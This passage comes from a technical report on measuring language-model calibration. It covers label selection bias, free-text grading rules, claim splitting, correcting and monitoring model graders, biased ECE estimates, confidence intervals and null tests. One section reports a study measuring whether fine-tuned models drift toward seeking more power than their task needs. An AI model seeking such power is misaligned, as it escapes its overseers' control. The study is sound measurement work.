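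*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) tested this kind of weighting on simulated patients and a perfectly calibrated model. When patients with the predicted condition were half as likely as the others to have a label, the model seemed to overestimate risk. Weighting each labeled patient by the inverse of their chance of having a label restored the correct calibration curve.

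Selecting answers by confidence distorts the results less. If staff review only low-confidence answers, the measured accuracy at each confidence level is still correct, but the overall gap may not be. In the worked example at the start of this report, a team that reviewed only the answers at 0.50 would call an overconfident model underconfident. Selecting answers by topic can also distort the measured accuracy at a single confidence level, because a model may be more accurate on some topics than on others at the same confidence.

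Following a model's advice can also remove the labels needed to evaluate it. Corbin and colleagues studied models that advise doctors to skip laboratory tests with predictable results. When doctors follow the advice, they never run the tests whose results the model was most certain about. In the study's simulation, the AUROC on the remaining tests understated the true value by up to 20 percent, enough for a hospital to abandon a useful system. Corbin and colleagues propose withholding the advice at random, for instance in 5 percent of cases, and giving those cases 20 times the weight in the evaluation. A company that sends high-confidence answers directly to customers and has staff check the rest needs a similar audit. Without one, it won't know whether the high-confidence answers were right, so it can't detect overconfidence in them.

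### Rules for marking free text

The evaluator needs a rule for deciding whether a free-text answer matches the reference answer. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) marked the answers to the same 790 questions in two ways. A rule based on shared words counted 25.9 percent of the answers as correct and left another 36.5 percent as ambiguous. A small Llama model used as a grader counted 54.6 percent as correct. Changing the rule would therefore move the calibration gap by 29 percentage points, even with the same answers and confidence figures.

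Word-overlap rules also need a cutoff for how much overlap counts as a match. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) compared such rules with human verdicts and found that their agreement depended heavily on the cutoff. Model graders agreed with people more closely, but they are sensitive to other choices. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, used models to label business texts and found that changing the prompt or the model moved the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They advise against using model labels where experts disagree about the right label.

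### Which target fits which output

Some outputs can't be checked against a single right answer. Hu and colleagues divide miscalibration into four kinds, according to which two things the evaluator compares.

| Kind | What the evaluator compares | Target | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Frequencies of repeated outputs | A distribution specified in the prompt | GPT-4o gives 7 over 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10 |
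| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | How often such claims are right | Stated confidence exceeds accuracy on short factual questions |
| Distributional | The spread of outputs | A reference distribution, estimated from people or data | Nearly identical answers to survey questions that divide people |
| Metacognitive | Estimates of the model's own competence or of an action's value | Actual success or benefit | The model answers from memory when it needs to look up current information |

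The calibration gap measures the semantic kind, and also the metacognitive kind if the outcome is success at a whole task. For example, if a coding agent estimates an 80 percent chance of fixing each of 100 bugs and fixes 60, its gap is +0.20.

In the other two rows, the evaluator learns nothing from judging a single output. The number 7 is a good reply to a request for a random number, and the fault only appears when the evaluator collects many replies and finds that 60 percent of them are 7, instead of the expected 10 percent. For survey questions, the evaluator must first decide whose opinions the outputs should match. Hu and colleagues point out that the prompt gives the target in the probabilistic case, but someone has to estimate it in the distributional case.

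An evaluator can score open questions with several acceptable answers in the usual way, giving 1 to any acceptable answer. But the confidence score must then be the probability that the answer is acceptable. For example, suppose an evaluator asks a model to name a French city and uses agreement among repeated samples as confidence. If the model spreads its replies evenly over ten real cities, its agreement is 0.10 and its accuracy is 1.0. The resulting gap of −0.90 doesn't measure how well the model knows French cities.

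### Long answers

A biography can contain thirty facts, some of them wrong, so a single verdict on the whole text loses most of the information. Evaluators usually have a model split the text into short claims and then check each claim against a source. Each claim gets its own confidence score and is marked right or wrong. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to write its answers as separate claims, with a confidence score for each.

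*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compared the calibration of seven models on individual claims and on whole responses. GPT-4o split each response into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google Search. Each response's score was the share of its claims that were true. Calibration was generally worse for individual claims than for whole responses. With one sampling method, Llama 3 8B had an expected calibration error of 0.056 for whole biographies and 0.100 for the claims in them.

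One reason to judge claims separately is that calibration errors can cancel within a response. Suppose a biography has five claims with a confidence of 0.9, of which three are true, and five with a confidence of 0.5, of which four are true. Its mean confidence and its share of true claims are both 0.7, so the response looks perfectly calibrated. But the gap is +0.30 for the claims at 0.9 and −0.30 for those at 0.5. A reader deciding which facts to verify needs these claim-level figures.

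How the text is split into claims also affects the result, as *DecMetrics* (2025) points out. Suppose an answer consists of one true sentence and one false one, and the model has a confidence of 0.80 in every claim. If each sentence counts as one claim, accuracy is 0.50 and the gap is +0.30. If the splitter breaks the true sentence into four claims and leaves the false one whole, accuracy is 0.80 and the gap disappears. *DecMetrics* also warns of splitters that replace a wrong date with the right one, so the checker never finds the mistake. *MedScore* (2025) describes medical claims that lose their conditions when a splitter cuts them too finely. For example, advice to take a drug unless the patient is pregnant can turn into advice to take the drug.

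Splitting responses into claims can be accurate in favorable conditions. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand. They found one claim that misstated the response, 13 that made no sense without their context, and three omissions. The texts were mainly biographies and science or geography articles, which are easier to split than conditional advice.

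### Questions on which people disagree

For some tasks the target is a distribution of human answers. Suppose 100 people read a pair of sentences, and 55 say that the second follows from the first while 45 say that it doesn't. A model that gives 0.55 to "follows" matches them exactly. But if the evaluator marked it against the majority vote over many such pairs, it would have an accuracy of 1.0 and a gap of −0.45, so it would look badly underconfident.

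*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) recommends comparing the model's probabilities with the full distribution of human answers for each item. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured how much the choice of target matters for temperature scaling, a form of recalibration that divides a model's raw scores by one fixed number before they become probabilities. Dogah fitted that number once to single labels and once to the full distribution of human answers, using photographs with about 51 labels each and sentence pairs with 100 each.

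The second version matched people better in all nine tests, lowering a Brier score against the human distribution by 0.079 on average for language and 0.003 for images. Some advantage was inevitable, because Dogah tuned the second version on that same score and on data from the same collection. The models were also small and old, with at most 340 million parameters. For DistilBERT on one set of sentence pairs, fitting the human distribution made the model better calibrated to people, lowering the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.140, but worse calibrated to the majority vote, raising the ordinary ECE from 0.091 to 0.130.

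The distribution of human answers makes sense as a target when the question is how people interpret something, though figures from one group may not hold for another. But if doctors disagree about a scan and a biopsy later settles the diagnosis, the biopsy result is the right target.

### Errors by model graders

A model grader can check thousands of answers cheaply, but its mistakes bias the gap in a predictable way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a grader by the share $q_1$ of right answers that it accepts and the share $q_0$ of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the share of answers the grader accepts is on average

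$$a = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Their example is a grader that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. It overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 0.75 and understates it above that. Applied to a perfectly calibrated model, such a grader gives these results:

| Confidence and true accuracy | Accuracy according to the grader | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | +0.08 |
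| 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

This is almost the same pattern as in the worked example, where the model really was overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.50. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from a reliability diagram based on a grader without knowing the grader's error rates. The grader also makes real changes look smaller. If true accuracy falls by 10 points, measured accuracy falls by only 6.

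With known error rates, the analyst can solve the equation for the true accuracy:

$$\theta = \frac{a + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the last row, this gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50, the correct value. The grader's error rates have to come from answers that people have also marked, and a small set of these leaves a wide margin of error. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers marked by people, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 9 percentage points either way at a true accuracy of 0.50, no matter how many answers the grader marks. Leaving out the correction can be worse. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that when the grader's bias was large, uncorrected 90 percent confidence intervals never contained the true value.

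The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for all the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a grader may make different errors on different models' answers, so one set of human labels may not support a comparison between the models. The grader's error rates could also differ between confidence levels if it more readily accepts wrong answers that sound certain.

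### When the grader changes

A grader is usually a model behind an interface, and its provider can update it without notice. If measured accuracy then falls, developers can't tell whether the product got worse or the grader got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to find out. Its method tracks quality scores between 0 and 1, but it would also work for right-or-wrong verdicts.

The main monitor uses a cheap grader on every item and a strong grader on a sample, and raises a system alarm when the evidence shows that quality has dropped. Li adds an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people scored before monitoring began. At regular intervals, the current strong grader scores a randomly chosen item from this set. A second e-process tracks the grader's score minus the human score and raises an alarm if that difference moves up or down from its starting value. An e-process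 is a running measure of evidence that developers can check at any time without inflating false alarms.

The product never touches the anchor items, so a change in the product can't affect these scores. Only a change in the grader can. Li's rule combines the two alarms, with a waiting period of $W$ items called the guard window:

- If neither alarm goes off, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor alarm goes off before the system alarm, or no more than $W$ items after it, the verdict is "grader". An anchor alarm with no system alarm gives the same verdict.
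- If the system alarm goes off and no anchor alarm follows within $W$ items, the verdict is "system".

The window is needed because a stricter grader also lowers the scores in the main monitor, and the false system alarm may come first.

Li tested the rule on assistant answers and on summaries. Each simulated run had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300. The main settings were 200 anchors, one anchor check for every five items, and a strong grader on 30 percent of the items. In one test, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the strong grader, which raised most scores by up to 0.07. The anchor alarm detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, and the rule never attributed the change to the system.

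All 60 runs simulated the same version change, so they don't show that the method would catch 60 different updates. The typical delay on assistant answers was also long, at 498 items. With only 50 anchors and a check every 20 items, the method caught the change in 4 of 60 runs. The main monitor reacts only to falling scores, so a more lenient grader could hardly have set it off by mistake.

A harder test used the same grader with a stricter prompt, which lowered scores on four of the five criteria for assistant answers by 0.04 to 0.15. This did cause false system alarms. In half of the 120 runs for each dataset, the product got worse at the same time. Li still counts "grader" as the correct verdict in those runs, because the main monitor is unreliable until the grader has a new baseline.

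| Guard window | Assistant answers, correct verdicts | Summaries, correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

Results were better for the summaries because the strict prompt lowered their scores more, which set off the anchor alarm sooner. The method fails with too few anchors. A separate test used an artificial drop in scores, 50 anchors and a check every 20 items. In that test, the rule attributed the drop to the system in 98 of 120 runs on assistant answers.

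When only the product got worse, the rule correctly identified it as the cause in 41 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 56 of 60 on summaries. Most failures were missed changes, but in two runs on each dataset the rule wrongly identified the grader as the cause. When nothing changed, the anchor alarm went off in 3 percent of runs. Rerunning a standard significance test after every new anchor score, a common alternative, gave false alarms in 75 percent of such runs on assistant answers.

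The method pools all topics, so it may miss a grader that has changed only on, say, programming questions. A "grader" verdict can also hide a real decline in the product. If standards change, the human scores can go out of date, and Li recommends labeling the anchors again.

A more lenient grader is a greater danger to calibration measurements than a stricter one because it hides overconfidence. Suppose the grader that Lee and colleagues describe starts to accept 40 percent of wrong answers instead of 30 percent. For a model that is right half the time, measured accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.65 and the calibration gap falls by 5 points, even though the model's answers and confidence have not changed.

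### Whether confidence can replace labels

Accuracy can't be reliably estimated from confidence figures alone, though that would take much less work than judging answers. Two deployments of a model could produce exactly the same list of confidence figures, with a mean of 0.75, while 90 percent of the answers are right in one and 60 percent in the other. The gaps would be −0.15 and +0.15. A method that uses only the confidence figures must give the same estimate for both deployments, so it will be wrong by at least 15 points for at least one of them, however many figures are collected.

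Having the new questions isn't enough to determine how accurately a model answers them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for an arbitrary classifier, even when an analyst knows everything about the old labeled data and the full distribution of the new inputs. The analyst also needs assumptions that fix how the right answers depend on the new inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a similar point about prediction sets. With more unlabeled inputs, an analyst can describe the inputs better but still can't tell which of several possible labeling rules applies to them.

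Label-free estimates can work when one of the following assumptions holds.

One way to estimate accuracy is to assume that the model is still calibrated, so that its mean confidence equals its accuracy. This method cannot measure a calibration gap, because it assumes that the gap is zero. Confidence-based performance estimation, a widely used open-source method, relies on this assumption, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that it typically overestimates performance when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

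In covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes. If a model still gets 90 percent of medical questions and 50 percent of historical ones right, but the share of medical questions falls from 50 to 20 percent and the rest are historical, its accuracy falls from 70 to 58 percent. An analyst can calculate this from the old labels and a count of the new questions by type, as long as the old data include every type of question in the new data.

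Under label shift, only the mix of correct labels changes. For example, more patients have a disease, but the disease looks the same. The analyst reweights the old data to match the new frequency of each label. Garg and colleagues give an example in which covariate shift and label shift fit the same unlabeled data but imply different error rates, so the analyst has to know which shift has occurred.

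Two methods estimate accuracy on new data by assuming that a relation found on labeled data still holds. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of labeled answers above it equals the accuracy, then use the share of new answers above it as the accuracy estimate. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on a range of image and text benchmarks, but they would still be identical for the two deployments above. *Operadic consistency* (2026) fits a line between accuracy and a consistency score on eleven models with labels. The line predicted a twelfth model's accuracy to within about 3 points on average, but this depends on the new model resembling the other eleven.

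Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found that disagreement from a second model identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did on exam questions, trivia and math problems. This helps catch errors the first model is confident about, but not misconceptions that both models learned.

Label-free recalibration has uneven results too. The method in *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B on exam questions from 0.175 to 0.048, about as well as temperature scaling with labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the ECE only from 0.286 to 0.142, while temperature scaling with labels reached 0.037. A developer without labels could not tell which of these results they had.

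*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from a model, and uses the human labels to correct errors in the model's labels. The more accurate the labeling model, the tighter the bound on the error rate. For the two deployments with identical confidence figures, even a random audit of 100 answers from each would be enough to show the difference, since about 90 would be right in one and about 60 in the other.

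## How large a gap must be to mean something

Chance moves the measured gap even when every verdict is correct. A calibrated model that gives 100 answers at 0.80 confidence will get 80 right on average, but it could easily get 76 or 84. In the signed gap, lucky and unlucky results average out to zero. The ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so a bin 4 points too high by luck and one 4 points too low both add to the total. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore almost always have an ECE above zero.

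### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated model

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model's confidence figures cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, and an evaluator sorts $n$ answers into ten bins of equal width. Each bin then holds $m = n/10$ answers. In a bin with confidence $p$, accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is about 0.80 times its standard deviation, so the expected gap in the bin is

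$$E\,|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b| \approx 0.80\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

The quantity $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 0.22 in the two outermost bins and 0.50 in the two middle ones, and it averages 0.40 over all ten. With 1,000 answers, $m$ is 100 and the expected ECE is 0.80 × 0.40 / 10, or about 0.03. With 100 answers, $m$ is 10 and the expected ECE is about 0.10. The same calculation for other numbers of bins gives these values:

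| Bins | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.045 | 0.014 |

Quadrupling the number of bins doubles the figure, and quadrupling the number of answers halves it. A team that tests 1,000 answers one month and 100 the next could see the model's ECE triple even if the model hasn't changed.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence figures followed those of a 110-layer image classifier. They drew 200 answers at a time and sorted them into 15 bins of equal width. Over a million repetitions, the measured error was consistently well above zero. They also found that the upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. If a bin has a true gap of 0.10 and chance moves it by 0.03 in either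 direction, the high and low readings average out, but if the true gap is zero, movement in either direction counts as error.

The values in the table don't apply directly to a language model that gives nearly all its answers at high confidence. If 1,000 answers all have a confidence of 0.95, a calibrated model's expected ECE is only about 0.006. An evaluator can find the right value by simulation, keeping the model's own confidence figures and drawing each outcome at random with that figure as its chance of being right. The evaluator then computes the ECE, repeats the process a thousand times and averages the results. For the worked example, with 600 answers at 0.95, 300 at 0.70 and 100 at 0.50, the average would be about 0.015, so the measured ECE of 0.07 is clear evidence of miscalibration. With the same proportions but only 100 answers, the average would be about 0.046, and a measured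 ECE of 0.07 would not be unusual.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Using fewer bins reduces this bias but can hide real errors. In the worked example, merging all the bins into one lowers the ECE from 0.07 to 0.05.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. They also prove that for any choice of bins, there is a case where the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. In an experiment, they recalibrated an image classifier and measured its error on 25,000 images. The error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high.

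The binned ECE can therefore be too high because of noise or too low because of cancellation. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive an upper limit on each bias and find the number of bins that minimizes the sum of the two limits. That number grows with the cube root of the number of answers, so doubling the bins requires eight times as many answers. They assume that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence and that confidence varies continuously. Their formula is a better guide to how the number of bins should grow than to the error in a particular test. With 1,000 answers and an accuracy that rises no faster than confidence, it guarantees only that the average error of the estimate is at most about 0.27.

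Stated percentages partly avoid this problem because models use few different values, at most 28 in Dai and Wang's test. An evaluator can give each value its own bin, so errors at different confidence levels can't cancel. The measured gaps for rarely used values will still be noisy.

### Better estimates of calibration error

The simplest remedy is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers. Equal-width bins put most of a confident model's answers into the top one or two bins, and equal-mass bins divide that crowded range more finely. Roelofs and colleagues found equal-mass bins more accurate for all the binned measures they tested. But equal-mass bins are awkward for language models, because many answers can have exactly the same confidence. GPT-5.2, for example, gave 42 percent of its answers a confidence of 95, so an evaluator using ten equal-mass bins would have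 to split those answers arbitrarily among at least five bins.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose a way to choose the number of bins. Their method adds equal-mass bins for as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They used it to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. The choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for seven classifiers, compared with three when they used the usual ECE. The method assumes that higher confidence never goes with lower accuracy. Their argument for this concerns models trained to maximize the likelihood of the right label, so it may not apply to percentages a language model states in words.

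#### Debiased estimates

A debiased estimate removes the part of the error that comes from noise. It works with the squared gap in each bin. The square of an average contains the product of each answer's error with itself, which is never negative, even when the model is calibrated. The debiased estimate leaves those products out and averages only the products of different answers' errors:

$$\widehat{g_b^2} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}(p_i - y_i)(p_j - y_j)$$

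If the answers are independent, the expected value of this average equals the squared true gap in the bin. In the worked example, the ordinary squared error over the three bins is 0.0070, and its square root is 0.084. The debiased figure is slightly lower, at 0.080. With a tenth of the answers and the same accuracy in each bin, the ordinary figure is still 0.084, but the debiased one falls to 0.03 because most of the ordinary figure could now be noise. These figures are L2 calibration errors and are not comparable with an ordinary ECE, because the ordinary L2 error is at least as large as the ECE on the same bins.

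Kumar and colleagues show that the number of answers needed for a debiased estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number needed for the ordinary estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins. Evaluators can therefore use finer bins, so that fewer errors cancel inside each one, but debiasing doesn't recover errors that still cancel.

#### Confidence intervals

In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) construct a confidence interval around a debiased estimate of the error. Ordinary intervals don't work well here because the estimate varies differently when the true error is zero, and because the interval shouldn't include negative errors. Their method accounts for both problems, and its interval includes zero when the estimate is small enough to be due to chance.

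They tried it on four language models that answered 100 business ethics questions and stated their confidence:

| Model | Ordinary ECE, 20 bins | Significantly miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.373 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.139 | No |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.090 | No |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.072 | No |

The last three results don't show that the models are calibrated, because large errors could go undetected with only 100 questions. The method also assumes that the answers are independent of each other and of the training data, that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, and that the confidence figures cover the whole range. Stated percentages fit the last assumption poorly.

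Another common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly samples the measured answers with replacement and recomputes the calibration error each time. Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals miss the true error too often when that error is small. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap gave an interval from 3.0 to 11.3 percent, which suggests miscalibration. Their own method gave an interval from 0 to 8.3 percent, which doesn't suggest miscalibration because it includes zero.

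#### Smooth and kernel estimates

Smooth and kernel estimates replace bins with a weighted average of nearby answers. To estimate accuracy at 0.83 confidence, they give heavy weight to answers at 0.82 and 0.84 and almost none to those at 0.70. This removes the jumps at bin edges, but the analyst still has to choose how wide a range counts as nearby, either directly or with a rule. A wide range hides errors, as a wide bin does, and a narrow one makes the estimate noisy. These methods also assume that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence.

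#### V-ECE

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, instead train a recalibration function on some of the answers and test it on the rest. The function $\hat{g}$ estimates the true accuracy at each confidence level. For the ordinary, absolute calibration error, only the direction of its correction matters:

$$\widehat{\text{CE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\hat{g}(p_i) - p_i\bigr)\,(y_i - p_i)$$

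In the worked example, suppose the function learns that 0.95 is too high and 0.50 is too low. On new answers with the same accuracy, the estimate is 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.07, the full error. If the function wrongly learns that 0.50 is too high, the estimate is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. For a calibrated model, the expected estimate is zero whatever the function learns. Mistakes by the function can only lower the expected estimate, so on average the method doesn't exaggerate miscalibration. It can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

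Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 binary classifiers, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true error. V-ECE and its variants overestimated the absolute error in 13 to 34 percent of tests, compared with 69 to 98 percent for most estimators that fit and measure on the same answers. But V-ECE was no more accurate overall than a plain ECE with 15 equal-mass bins. Its advantages were clearer for the squared error and for predictions over many labels. The classifiers worked on tables of data, most had small calibration errors, and the smallest test set had 915 cases, so the results are weak evidence about a language model tested on 100 questions.

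### The margin of error of the signed gap

The signed gap needs none of these corrections, and its margin of error is easy to calculate. If $B$ is the Brier score and $G$ the signed gap, the standard error of the gap for independent answers is

$$\text{SE}(G) = \sqrt{\frac{B - G^2}{n}}$$

In the worked example, the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.1705 - 0.0025)/1000}$, or 0.013. The 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, so for the gap of +0.05 it runs from about +0.02 to +0.08. With only 100 answers, the interval would run from −0.03 to +0.13. That includes zero, so the same gap would not be enough to call the model overconfident.

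A very large sample creates the opposite problem, because a million answers can establish a gap of 0.001, which is too small to affect any decision. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) designs pass-or-fail tests for forecasts in areas such as weather and robotics, and recommends setting a tolerance before the test. It also suggests testing only for overconfidence where underconfidence does no harm. In the worked example, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level shows that the gap is above 0.028, so the model fails if the tolerance is 0.02 but not if it is 0.03. The verdict would mean little if the developer chose the tolerance after seeing the result.

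### Comparing two models or two dates

To find out whether a gap has changed, the evaluator should ask the same questions both times. Some questions are hard for every model, and a new set that happens to contain more of them will raise the gap even if nothing else has changed. With the same questions, the evaluator can take the difference for each one:

$$d_i = (p_i - y_i)_{\text{second}} - (p_i - y_i)_{\text{first}}$$

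The mean of these differences is the change in the signed gap. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The standard error is smaller when the errors on the two dates are more alike.

A paired bootstrap does the same for measures that aren't simple averages. The evaluator draws questions at random with replacement, keeps both answers to each question together, and recomputes the difference between the two dates. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the differences form the interval. If a test includes several wordings of a question, the evaluator must draw them together because they aren't independent. For differences in ECE, the bootstrap has the same weakness near zero that Sun and colleagues found. ECE's upward bias also doesn't fully cancel when a well-calibrated model is compared with a badly calibrated one, so the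 signed gap or a debiased error is safer to compare.

Before the test, the evaluator should also calculate the minimum detectable change, the smallest change that the test would probably detect. For a test at the standard 5 percent significance level with an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of that size, the minimum is 2.8 standard errors. The next table uses the spread of errors in the worked example and assumes a correlation of 0.7 between errors on the same question at the two dates.

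| Questions | Different questions each time | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 5 points | 3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |

A developer who wants to detect a 5-point change therefore needs about 1,000 answers on each date if the questions are new, or a little over 300 if they are the same. Checking every week instead of once creates more chances for a false alarm, so weekly checks require other methods.

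Reusing questions is also risky because they may end up in a later version's training data. Sun and colleagues measured an image classifier's calibration on a mixture of new images and images from its training set. The measured error fell as they included more training images, and it was close to zero with training images alone. The gap on an old, public set of questions could likewise shrink because the model was trained on them.

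### Checking that the measurement reads zero

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies this approach to drift in traits, such as whether a model seeks more power than its task needs, rather than drift in confidence. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice, varied the share of harmful advice, and checked how the models' answers to unrelated questions changed. The test of self-interest had 30 questions with six wordings each.

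Kaplan first ran a null test, in which every version of a model answered every question twice. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 versions, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95 percent interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan also reports the smallest change that each comparison could detect. For self-interest, it was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasoned before answering and about 8 points when it didn't. For a test with 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models and little from the grader, so adding questions would reduce it more than improving the grader would. By the same calculation, distinguishing a rate of 0.4 percent from 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent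 replies from each model.

When a comparison finds no change, Kaplan states how large a change it could have missed. A version of Qwen trained on 75 percent harmful advice scored within 3 points of one trained only on correct advice when both reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, the same version scored 30 points lower, so a finding of no change applies only to the settings tested.

Scores for an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and a null test that compares two runs in the same session wouldn't reveal this variation. Someone who measures calibration in March and again in June needs a null test that also covers such differences, for example by running an unchanged open-weight model on both dates.

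### A study with fifteen questions per condition

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) tested whether models become more or less confident as a conversation builds on their own earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each answered 15 questions in each condition: five factual, five technical and five open-ended. In the conversation condition, the model received each question followed by four neutral requests to elaborate. In the control condition, it received the same question five times, each in a new conversation.

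| Model and condition | ECE, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Change in mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, control | 0.327 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 | +0.002 |
| GPT-5.2, control | 0.354 | 0.123 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.144 | −0.006 |
| GPT-5.2, conversation | 0.355 | 0.196 | 0.484 | 0.059 | 0.629 | +0.007 |

In the control condition, Gemini's ECE fell by 0.322 between the first run and the second, although neither the model nor the question had changed. Each run was a new conversation, and the model retains no information from one to the next, so it couldn't have improved. The control condition is therefore a null test, and the measurement failed it by showing a change where there was none. Harshavardhan instead concludes that calibration naturally improves when a model sees a question again, and that its earlier answers in a conversation disrupt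 this improvement.

A few answers being marked differently would be enough to produce these figures. With 15 questions, each answer changes accuracy by 0.067. If Gemini's confidence averaged about 0.995, its ECE would be about 0.33 with ten right answers and 0.005 with fifteen. The fall is therefore consistent with five more answers being marked right. The study reports that most of the change came from the five open-ended questions, which it describes as having no single correct answer, and it gives no rule for grading them.

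Chance alone is also a poor explanation for the control results. Random changes in the verdicts would be unlikely to give Gemini one high ECE followed by four nearly identical low ones, and the first run had the highest ECE for all three models. A difference in how the first run was graded or recorded seems more likely.

Similarly, four more wrong verdicts would account for most of GPT-5.2's rise from 0.355 to 0.629 in conversation. They would add 4/15, or 0.267, and the rise in confidence would add 0.007, for the reported increase of 0.274. If four verdicts change and each is equally likely to go either way, all four will go in the same direction one time in eight. Harshavardhan reports that the ECE varied significantly between turns for Claude and GPT-5.2, but such a test can't show whether the model's answers or the grading changed. A later reply that only elaborates may be harder to grade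 than the original answer.

The confidence figures are more useful because they don't depend on the grading. Claude's mean confidence fell by 3.2 points over the conversation (95 percent interval about 0.4 to 6.0), compared with 0.4 points in the control. Nearly all of the fall came from the five open-ended questions. If none of the three models tested had really changed, there would still be about an 8 percent chance of at least one showing a result this strong. This is a reason to repeat the experiment with all 150 questions that Harshavardhan prepared. Under the assumptions used for the table of detectable changes, using 150 questions instead of 15 would lower the smallest reliably detectable change in the signed gap from 23 points to about 7.

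## When a gap shows overconfidence

If a model averages 88 percent confidence and gets 79 percent of its answers right, the natural conclusion is that it is overconfident. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The confidence figure is the model's probability that its answer is right, and not a side effect of the prompt or the scale.
2. The verdicts on the answers are correct.
3. The gap is larger than chance would produce.
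4. The questions resemble the ones that the conclusion is about, including in difficulty.

A different prompt, a flawed grader or a sample of only 100 questions can move a gap by several points. The same model can also be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

### Eleven models and six sets of questions

The figures of 88 and 79 percent come from Michael and colleagues, who published their analysis plan before running the tests. They compared five reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4) with six chat models, all from 2025 or earlier. For most question sets, each model reasoned briefly, answered, and gave a probability from 0 to 1 for its answer or for every option. The table shows averages across the eleven models, with gaps computed before rounding.

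| Question set | Task | Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
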